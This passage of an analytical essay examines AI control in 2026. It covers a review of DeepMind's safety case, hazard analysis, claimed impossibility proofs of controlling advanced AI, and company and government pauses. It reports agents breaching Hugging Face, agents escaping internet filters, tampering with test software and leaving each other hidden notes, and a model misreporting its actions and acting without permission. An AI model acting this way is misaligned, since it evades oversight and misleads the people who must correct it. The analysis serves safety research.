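The reviewers also objected to how the claim about stealth relies on human oversight. DeepMind assumed that its AI would be overseen at least as well as human employees are, and that such oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind did not specify in its case who would check the AI's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut it down. An AI can also act faster than an employee and produce more than people can review, and many copies of it share the same faults. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being noticed.

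The reviewers also gave examples of great damage that involved no stealth. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike crash exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both events were accidents, but if ordinary checks can miss an error that nobody is hiding, an AI may not need exceptional stealth to get something harmful past them.

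The Hugging Face breach, three months after the review, supports this objection. The agents were not especially stealthy. They set off an alert in June and crashed a service in July, yet still had time to break into another company. They did not cause severe harm by the reviewers' definition, and the model came from a different company and was being tested with reduced safeguards. Even so, how much stealth an AI needs depends on what people do when they notice it.

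The other main objection is that testing the product is not enough. Nine of the eleven tests on situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so they were less informative than their number suggested. But the reviewers thought better tests would not solve the problem. A result for one version may not hold after an update. The testing software may have faults, or the model may tamper with it, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. The company may weaken its oversight under commercial pressure, or lack people with the right skills. Aviation and nuclear regulators therefore examine how a company operates as well as its products.

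The reviewers claimed that the argument had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not that the model would cause it. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They also had little contact with the company, so some of the missing documents may exist.

### What the method cannot supply

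Whole-system analysis does not show how likely each hazard is. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating probabilities but gave up, because there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps and no record of catastrophic cases to count. They also chose not to rank the hazards. A company that could afford only three repairs would therefore have to use its own judgement to choose from about 30 types of causal scenario, and a regulator could not use the list to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

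The results also depend on the analysts. Two teams with the same documents could draw different control structures and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate and sort about 250 scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed the selection. Barrett and colleagues add that no method of this kind can guarantee finding every hazard. The evidence that the method works for AI comes partly from a small group of researchers, since Sean Fillingham co-wrote both STPA papers and the DeepMind review, and Stephen Barrett led two of the three.

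Applying STPA to the breach afterwards was easy, because the outcome showed which connections mattered. Analyses done beforehand are a better test of the method, and both STPA papers appeared before the breach. The month before it, Carlucci and colleagues correctly identified late shutdowns, delayed warnings and agents that work around a restriction. They also noted that agents might find unmonitored channels and use them to communicate. But their control structure contained only one coding agent, with no connection to any other. They dropped a scenario in which an agent leaks data through side effects of its work, because it seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. Barrett and colleagues excluded interactions between agents from their study.

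## Claimed proofs that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Several writers claim to have proved that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI, however well its makers design it and however much they spend. If they are right, such an AI cannot be fixed the way the Gripen and the RBMK were. Their arguments draw on computer science, cybernetics, evolution and systems theory, and most of the dispute about each one concerns a single step.

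### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a new program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. The new program would then stop when run on its own text if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

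In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result by proving that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which works for harm as follows. For any program and input, one can build a second program that simulates the original on that input and does something harmful if the simulation stops. The second program causes harm exactly when the original stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem.

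Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, restates their argument, which comes to this:

1. A superintelligent AI can run any program, and the world can supply any input.
2. At least one of the things it can do would harm people.
3. Perfect containment requires a procedure that decides, for every program and input, whether harm will follow.
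4. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, so perfect containment is impossible.

The link to the halting problem is sound, but the claim that containment requires a verdict on every program is doubtful. Engineers choose what to build, so they can reject any program they cannot verify, including some that are safe.

Suppose a company runs other people's programs on its computers and fears only the loss of its files. Its checker accepts a program only if the text contains no command that could delete a file or run further code.

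| Program | Safe? | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a column of figures | Yes | Accept |
| Deletes every file | No | Reject |
| Deletes every file if 2 + 2 = 5 | Yes | Reject |
| Deletes every file if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes | Nobody knows | Reject |

Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but nobody has proved that none exists. The checker does not have to settle the question. If the programmer changes the program to print the number instead of deleting files, the checker will accept it.

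This safety means the company loses some useful programs. If 900 of 1,000 programs are safe and the checker accepts only 600, all of them safe, the company loses 300 safe programs and lets in no harmful ones. A better checker could recover some of the 300. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes the limit well, and a rulebook with that limit can still reject every unsafe program.

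The Linux operating system has used a checker like this for years. Users can load small programs into its core only if a verifier can establish that they will finish and stay within their permitted memory. The verifier rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. The verifier itself also has to be correct, and bugs in it have let unsafe programs through.

Rice's theorem also has an exception that matters for design. If a computer has no means of deleting files, no program on it can delete them, so there is no need to decide whether a particular program will. This approach, inherent safety, removes the second premise of the containment argument. It is much harder to achieve with an AI that talks to people, since the AI could do harm through what it tells them.

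In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that safety should come from the architecture, and that developers should use only models that always halt. Halting isn't enough, because a program can do harm before it halts. Even among programs that always halt, no procedure can decide which are harmless on infinitely many inputs. Developers would also have to limit the inputs and running time.

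Real computers have finite memory, so checking every possible state would in principle settle any such question about them. But 300 bits of memory already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For real machines, the obstacle is usually the amount of work required rather than logical impossibility. It took roughly 20 person-years to prove that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating system core, met their specification.

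This is also why the reply is less reassuring for frontier AI than for file deletion. Nobody can prove much about a network with hundreds of billions of learned numbers, or define harm precisely enough for a checker to use. The theorem doesn't prevent a company from running only what it can verify, but that company would have to give up every current frontier model.

Haider adds an argument about AI systems that design their successors. Suppose an AI takes only actions that it can prove safe, and its task is to build a more capable AI that follows the same rule. The obvious way to justify building the successor is to prove that whatever it proves safe will be safe. But the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own proofs sound, so the AI cannot approve its successor on that ground alone. Löb's theorem does not rule out other means of control.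 The AI could still check one particular proof, and people could keep both systems behind the same barrier.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims much more, rejecting most current approaches to AI safety and saying that there are "no computational escape routes". A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as neural networks, that contains a close match for any continuous function. Polynomials are another such family. Some would be disastrous as rules for steering an aircraft, but engineers use harmless ones every day. Someone deciding whether to use a particular function needs to know whether that function is dangerous, not whether others in its family are.

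### How much a controller has to match

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a law that people often use to argue that humans cannot control a more capable AI. He called it the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can take. If $V_D$ is the variety of disturbances, $V_R$ the variety of the controller's responses and $V_O$ the variety of outcomes, then

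$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

With 12 possible disturbances and 3 responses, even a perfect controller must allow at least 4 different outcomes. It would need 12 responses to hold the system to a single outcome. An AI can do far more things than its overseers have responses for, so Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to imply that they cannot control it.

But the formula holds only if, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. It also counts outcomes separately even when the difference between them doesn't matter. If all 4 outcomes in the example are within the safe limits, 3 responses may be enough. If a designer changes the system so that the 12 disturbances have only 3 distinct effects, 3 responses may be enough to hold it to one outcome. A thermostat with two settings can keep a room comfortable even though the air contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules, because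 it has to control only their average energy.

The controller therefore has to match only the variety that affects whether the system stays within safe limits. This is still difficult, and a clever opponent makes it harder. When OpenAI closed the flaws its agents had used to reach the internet, the agents found another way out within two days. Removing the connection blocks every route at once, so the defender doesn't need a separate response to each.

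The law also leaves out how hard it is to choose the right response. A reviewer who can only approve or block an AI's messages has two responses, which could be enough for any number of messages because a blocked message has no effect. The difficulty is telling which messages to block. Adding reviewers may help if they are short of time, but not if none of them can recognise the danger.

### Landry and Ellen on self-sufficient machines

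Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him and has published explanations of it, start from physics and evolution rather than from computer programs. They consider a population of machines that mines, manufactures and replaces its own parts without any help from people. Their case has four premises:

1. The machines' code and parts keep changing through learning, wear and imperfect replacement.
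2. Variants whose side effects help them to last or multiply become more common, whether or not any machine intends this.
3. Making and running hardware favours conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
4. A controller can detect, predict and correct only a tiny part of the machines' effects, while selection works through all of them.

They conclude that the machines will gradually remake the environment to suit hardware and that people will die out. They call this process substrate-needs convergence, and Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years.

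The premises about change and selection are plausible for such a population. But the argument also depends on the premise about control, which has the same gap as the simple use of Ashby's law. A controller that misses most effects may still catch the dangerous ones, such as a rise in temperature, which would be easy to measure. To close the gap, Landry and Ellen would have to show that some lethal change must get past every possible controller. Ellen answers that temperature is a misleading example, because people depend on countless other conditions that nobody could track in full. He may be right, but his main summary leaves out the formal reasoning that would establish this.

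In a long online exchange with Ellen, one critic agreed that the machines' physical needs would create real pressure, but saw no reason why it must outweigh every opposing pressure. Most Hindus in India have refrained from eating cattle for many centuries, although doing so would sometimes be profitable. A machine civilisation might keep a similar rule about leaving the Earth habitable, and protect it with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once for the rule to be broken.

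Ellen replied that people and cattle need nearly the same environment, while people and machines do not, and that a few thousand years of custom is a short time in evolutionary terms. Nearly every machine would have to follow the rule, because a small group that broke it could be enough to defeat it. He also thought that redundancy works only when engineers know what they are protecting and conditions are fairly stable. Machines that keep learning would keep acquiring functions that the original safeguards did not cover.

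This last reply is the strongest part of his case. Machines could copy a safety rule almost perfectly, since a 256-bit checksum would miss only about one in 10⁷⁷ random changes. But they would have to change other code to learn, and an unchanged rule can have new effects when everything around it changes. This suggests that long-term control would be difficult, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

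Arguments about the very long term also tend to assume that a small risk eventually becomes a certainty. If the risk of disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is about 37% over a century and almost zero over a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all time is only about 2%. Whether the annual risk rises or falls therefore matters more here than the length of time. Nobody knows how the risk from a self-sufficient machine population would change, and it might well rise.

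No such population exists. Today's AI depends on mines, factories and power stations that people run, so people can still follow Landry and Ellen's recommendation not to build the system they describe. Ellen accepts that practical impossibility would be enough to justify restricting AI development, so his policy does not depend on the claim of logical impossibility.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has gathered impossibility results from many fields and also makes a more general argument, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for the first safe place. Under what he calls aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to one. Under delegated control,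 it ignores the request and does whatever it thinks is best for the passenger, such as stopping at a gym. Each successive version gives the passenger less control in exchange for better judgement by the car, so none offers both complete control and complete safety.

This seems right, but few people want complete control in that sense. The Gripen's revised software blocks commands that the plane's control surfaces cannot follow, which makes pilots safer by giving them slightly less control.

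*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Yampolskiy's argument from an interview as a list of premises. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to perpetual motion. He thinks that to guarantee safety, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without bugs, then keep it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has done this for any complex software, and formal verification never reaches complete certainty.

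The weak step is treating safety as the absence of bugs. The Gothenburg railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed, so a bug in one usually caused a delay rather than a collision. The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong, because a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, and nobody has found a law that a safe AI would break.

Two of his other premises are harder to answer. The first is that developers could not learn from an existential catastrophe the way Soviet engineers learned from Chernobyl, because nobody would get a second chance. The second is that a self-modifying system could store part of its code outside itself, where an inspection of the system would not find it. OpenAI's agents did something a little like this in 2026 when they left one another notes on a shared service. An inspector therefore has to check every place the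 system can write to, and a designer can limit the number of those places.

If Yampolskiy's conclusion is only that nobody can guarantee perfect safety forever, most safety engineers would agree. Haider, who relies heavily on his work, concludes from this that developers should stop pursuing perfect containment and put their money and computing power into imperfect safeguards, such as monitoring, that keep the risk small.

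### Structural admissibility

Several papers from 2026 claim that safety depends on deciding, before an AI acts, whether the action is admissible, because later oversight cannot restore what a bad action has destroyed. This work has had little outside scrutiny. *Structural Impossibility as the Missing Safety Layer in AI Systems* (2026) is a report on Zenodo, a site where researchers deposit their own work. MxBv self-published the theory in *Transaction-Level Admissibility Stops Bad Actions* and has patent applications on related methods. The other papers discussed here are preprints, which appear without peer review.

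The basic point is correct when harm is irreversible, since an audit cannot bring back someone who has died or make stolen information secret again. But an audit can still prevent further harm.

*LERA* (2026) more usefully distinguishes between allowing an action unless someone stops it and blocking it until someone has made a judgement. Many systems with human oversight do the first, and the paper argues for the second. It dismisses existing approval procedures as optional too readily, because a system that needs two keys already blocks actions by default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* suggests limiting what an AI can do without further permission, so that reviewers can concentrate on the most consequential decisions and approval doesn't become a formality.

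MxBv's theory concerns systems that gradually use up their ability to continue safely, even though every action they take is permitted. This happened at Chernobyl, where operators removed the fixed absorbers over several years as a normal part of running the reactor, and each removal made it less stable. Checking actions individually can miss this kind of decline, which is why viability theory deals with what a system can still do from its present state.

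The theory then gives each system a budget of "internal time", $\tau$, which can only fall, and treats the system as admissible while $\tau$ stays above a minimum. MxBv's conclusion that lost viability "does not recover" is therefore true by definition. However, Soviet engineers recovered much of the RBMK's lost stability by putting absorbers back. Someone could answer that this changed the reactor's structure, so it was no longer the same kind of system, but the claim would then allow lost viability to be restored by changing the system.

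The theory also forbids the system to use the boundary of admissibility when choosing its actions, because the system would learn to optimise against that boundary. Given Goodhart's law, this is a fair worry about reward models, but a general ban would be harmful. The Gripen's revised software makes the aircraft safer by using such a boundary, the maximum rate at which its control surfaces can move. MxBv lists tests that could refute the theory, but they require an independent way to measure internal time and apply only to systems that meet the theory's own definition.

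Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, call an institution that runs AI agents "strongly governable" only if every outside effect passes through a checkpoint that nothing can bypass, and the decision is recorded before the effect and can be reconstructed later. They then derive that an institution without these features is not strongly governable. This follows from the definition and does not show that such an institution is unsafe.

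Romanchuk and Bondar's better idea is to require a decision whenever an agent gains a tool, permission or new connection, even if nothing outside has changed yet. They also admit that their guarantee fails if the designers forget to list a channel. OpenAI's shared software service was a forgotten channel.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a "boundary stabilization theorem". They measure the control that a person, institution or AI has as

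$$\lambda \times \iota \times \rho \times \phi$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of decisions, $\iota$ their average impact, $\rho$ how widely they take effect, and $\phi$ the share that take effect without real outside review. The theorem has three conditions: no AI has authority over irreversible decisions, no AI directly controls critical resources, and an AI's power to expand itself grows no faster than a limit that outsiders set. The conclusion is that a human institution keeps the most control.

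This does not follow. Suppose an institution makes 10 unreviewed decisions a day with an impact of 1,000 each, and an AI makes a million small, reversible ones with an impact of 0.1 each. If $\rho$ and $\phi$ are 1 for both, the AI scores 100,000 and the institution 10,000, although the AI meets every condition. The proof leaves out such cases because it covers only the most important decisions, which the conditions have already reserved for people. Limiting how fast an AI's power grows also does not limit how large that power eventually becomes.

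As a design rule, the proposal is still sensible, and it relies on human authority rather than replacing it. The warning about volume is also sound. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

Sarma (2026) similarly argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems built by optimisation can never be governed by norms. The argument depends on the premise that maximising an objective determines everything such a system does. This is doubtful even for a language model by itself, which normally calculates likely next words from fixed weights and does not search for the highest reward as it runs. A deployed system also has filters, permissions and an off switch that are not part of the maximising. If a permission system removes an action from the list of options, the AI cannot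 trade that limit for a higher reward. Sarma would call this a rule and not a norm, but a machine such as a thermostat can be controllable without understanding norms.

Some of the papers that favour deciding in advance also explain why this is not enough. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calls for every plan to be authorised before it starts, but notes that some dangers depend on the state of the world at the time, which nobody can observe beforehand. A designer who decides everything in advance must either guess that state or assume the worst case, and assuming the worst case would block almost every useful action. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) concedes that a perfect checkpoint would enforce a harmful policy as reliably as a good one. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) therefore relies partly on later oversight to make advance decisions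 acceptable. Its system can pause, ask for an audit or pass a doubtful case upwards, and people have a procedure for revising the rules.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more exact way of deciding in advance. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof might show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

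This approach deals with the halting problem as the file checker does, by not running any AI that lacks a proof. It satisfies Ashby's law if the specification picks out the effects that matter and the AI has enough responses to control them. Landry and Ellen's concern becomes whether the world model includes side effects that develop slowly over centuries.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough model or specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and guarantees nothing about the world unless the symbols describe it accurately. He argues that the threats people fear most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that predicting their behavior would also require precise measurements of their initial state.

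An error in the model can easily outweigh the benefit of the proof. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%. Putting more resources into the proof would hardly change that figure, while a better model could reduce it a lot. A developer can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and shuts the system down when they differ, provided there is time to do so and shutting down is safe.

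The critics' case is weaker for narrow tasks. An AI that helps balance an electricity grid has to keep voltages and frequencies within known limits, and engineers already have good equations for grids. No comparable specification exists for an assistant that gives medical advice or writes software. Even in a well-understood field, the model has to include the people who use the system. Saab's engineers could calculate how the Gripen fighter would respond to its controls, but they misjudged how a pilot would move the stick.

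## Slowing and stopping frontier AI in 2026: what authority and time can buy

If nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, a company or government can still slow or stop its development while learning more. AI training is easier to stop than many dangerous activities. An X-29 aircraft crashes if its controller stops, but a company can end a training run at any moment and leave the half-trained model on a disk, where it does nothing.

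This kind of authority can work without perfect foresight, but someone must notice trouble early and have both the right and the ability to stop the work before harm occurs. Engineers must then use the time to remove the cause. Uber kept its test cars off public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash and came back with software that braked much sooner. AI developers who did the same whenever a model misbehaved could stay within safe limits despite many mistakes, as long as every mistake could be repaired.

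### What the companies stopped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether the policy requires a pause could therefore depend on how close rivals are, even when the model and its safeguards are the same.

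OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped or delayed several pieces of work later in the year. In every case the company itself decided.

| Decision | Evidence | What continued | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Smaller training runs and tests | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
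| OpenAI, August: hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Smaller runs to test the safeguards | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September: pause for its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra not released | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | Plans to train its base model further | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
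| Anthropic, November: next model's pretraining delayed | No single incident | Small-scale research | A review of progress in January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the August pause followed the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual jobs resume after checking them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure computers, starting with safety research. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

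The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The restart had been conditional on more evidence of alignment, which left OpenAI to judge how much was enough. On 20 September, 23 days later, an agent escaped to an outside chatbot, so the August pause had evidently not closed every route to the internet. OpenAI responded with a wider pause.

It is unclear exactly when the September pause ended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company had changed by then. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train with no live internet access, and it has disconnected whole computing clusters from the internet. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out. Disconnecting the clusters is a bigger structural change than improving a filter, because an agent that finds a gap in one layer still has no connection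 to use. But customers' agents do have internet access, so OpenAI still needs another way to find out how its models behave online.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model again, and in November it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

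This seems to have been a sound decision on good evidence, made before the model reached customers. It also cost OpenAI relatively little, since the company could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

Anthropic delayed its next model without an emergency. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the aims were to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. The February policy doesn't seem to have required the delay, so a company can show restraint without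 a binding rule, though it is then also free to change its mind.

### What governments can compel

A public authority could make an unwilling company stop. The European Union comes closest to having this power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to do so. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider doesn't comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

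These powers mostly apply too late for a case like the July breach. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage was internal, so an order to withdraw it from sale would have had no effect.

Speed is another problem. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after they first stole its data, and no commission or court could have acted in that time. A regulator can still decide in advance which tests may run and under what conditions, and leave emergency stops to people and machines inside the company.

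The American arrangement relies on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

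The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies according to BetaKit, or seven according to Libnanews (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral were among them. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when things go wrong. Libnanews notes that the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

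| Measure | Can anyone force a company to stop? | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by ordering a model off the EU market | Mainly models already on the market | Up to 3% of turnover |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, auditors, board oversight | None |
| Paris Call | No | Testing, warnings, shutdown | None announced |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, including training and internal use | Companies at or near the frontier | Not yet law |

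Amodei's proposal would fill the largest gap in the EU's powers. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Officials could block any of these steps through a defined procedure if the risk to society was unacceptable. A company that had followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

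In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That answer is convenient for OpenAI, but it is also a valid objection, because an order against one developer would leave the others free to continue.

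### The case for an extra year or two

Amodei (2026) made the fullest case for buying time in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do.

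His argument depends on what researchers can learn from the models they already have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable and used it to improve alignment. They would also have time to run their own operations more carefully, test models more thoroughly, and study their internals.

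The delays of 2026 were much shorter than the time Amodei asked for. Anthropic's lasted six weeks, or 6% to 12% of that time, and OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks.

Mynavi News reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety, security and similar work in the months before the announcement, and that more than 100 others were moving. This gives the safety teams people who know how the training systems work, and takes those employees away from making models more capable.

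How much time extra people save depends on how much of the work can be divided among them. Suppose a project takes ten months, eight of which consist of tasks that different people can do at once. Twice as many people could finish it in six months. If only two months of the work can be divided, they would still need nine. Checking thousands of training environments for flaws is easy to divide. Finding a new way to tell whether a model is deceiving its overseers may be harder to divide, since each experiment depends on the result of the last.

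AI may do some of this work. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, and Anthropic lets a new model help with safety research as soon as it judges the model safe to use internally. Such help would make each month of delay more valuable. But a model that can't be trusted to report its own actions honestly, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, is a poor choice for checking whether other models are honest. Researchers would need to verify its results without relying on its account of them.

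### A waiting period between models

Amodei's most specific idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and train their successors with little or no human help. Anthropic is trying out a rule that, for 14 days, a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period.

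Even a fixed delay could matter, as a simple example shows. Suppose the first successor takes six months to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the next one. Without a waiting period, an unlimited number of successors would arrive within a year. The table gives the month in which each successor would be ready.

| Successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
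| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3rd | 10.5 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| 5th | 11.6 | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| 10th | 12.0 | 16.1 | 34.2 |

The wait has little effect at first but a large one once the models are fast. It slows the growth itself, as halving the growth rate did for the unstable quantity $x$, so it gives people more time than a single pause of the same length. The numbers are invented and assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, researchers would continue working with older models, so the delay would be smaller.

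Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. In the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl, a design flaw meant that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. The details of a waiting period matter too. For example, a rule that starts the waiting period when training ends has to specify whether the company may use copies of the model saved a week earlier.

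### Rivals and computing power

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will not. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a company's six-month lead. If the company paused alone for a year or two, it would fall behind, and the new leader might be less careful. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay.

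Amodei accepts much of this, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He wants American companies to slow down together and the US government to negotiate with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and asks whether he would support a pause if every relevant developer took part.

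Companies can't easily agree on a pause alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told staff in September about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement looked difficult. One obstacle is competition law, which competitors may break by agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

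That support was missing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction is understandable, since the proposal asks China to cooperate on safety while restricting the chips it can buy. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

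A second objection is that computing power accumulates during a pause. Suppose the largest training run that companies can afford doubles every six months. A developer that stops for a year could then return with a run four times the size of its last, having skipped the intermediate run that might have revealed a new problem. Under the same assumption, a six-week delay allows a run about 17% larger, which is a minor concern. The objection is serious for long pauses that end on a fixed date.

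One answer is to limit each increase in AI capability. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits would rise only as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, so more computing power would not entitle a company to cross it.

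OpenAI suggested perplexity as one measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of pieces. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's plan to also use other evaluations is essential.

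### Is there enough known work to do?

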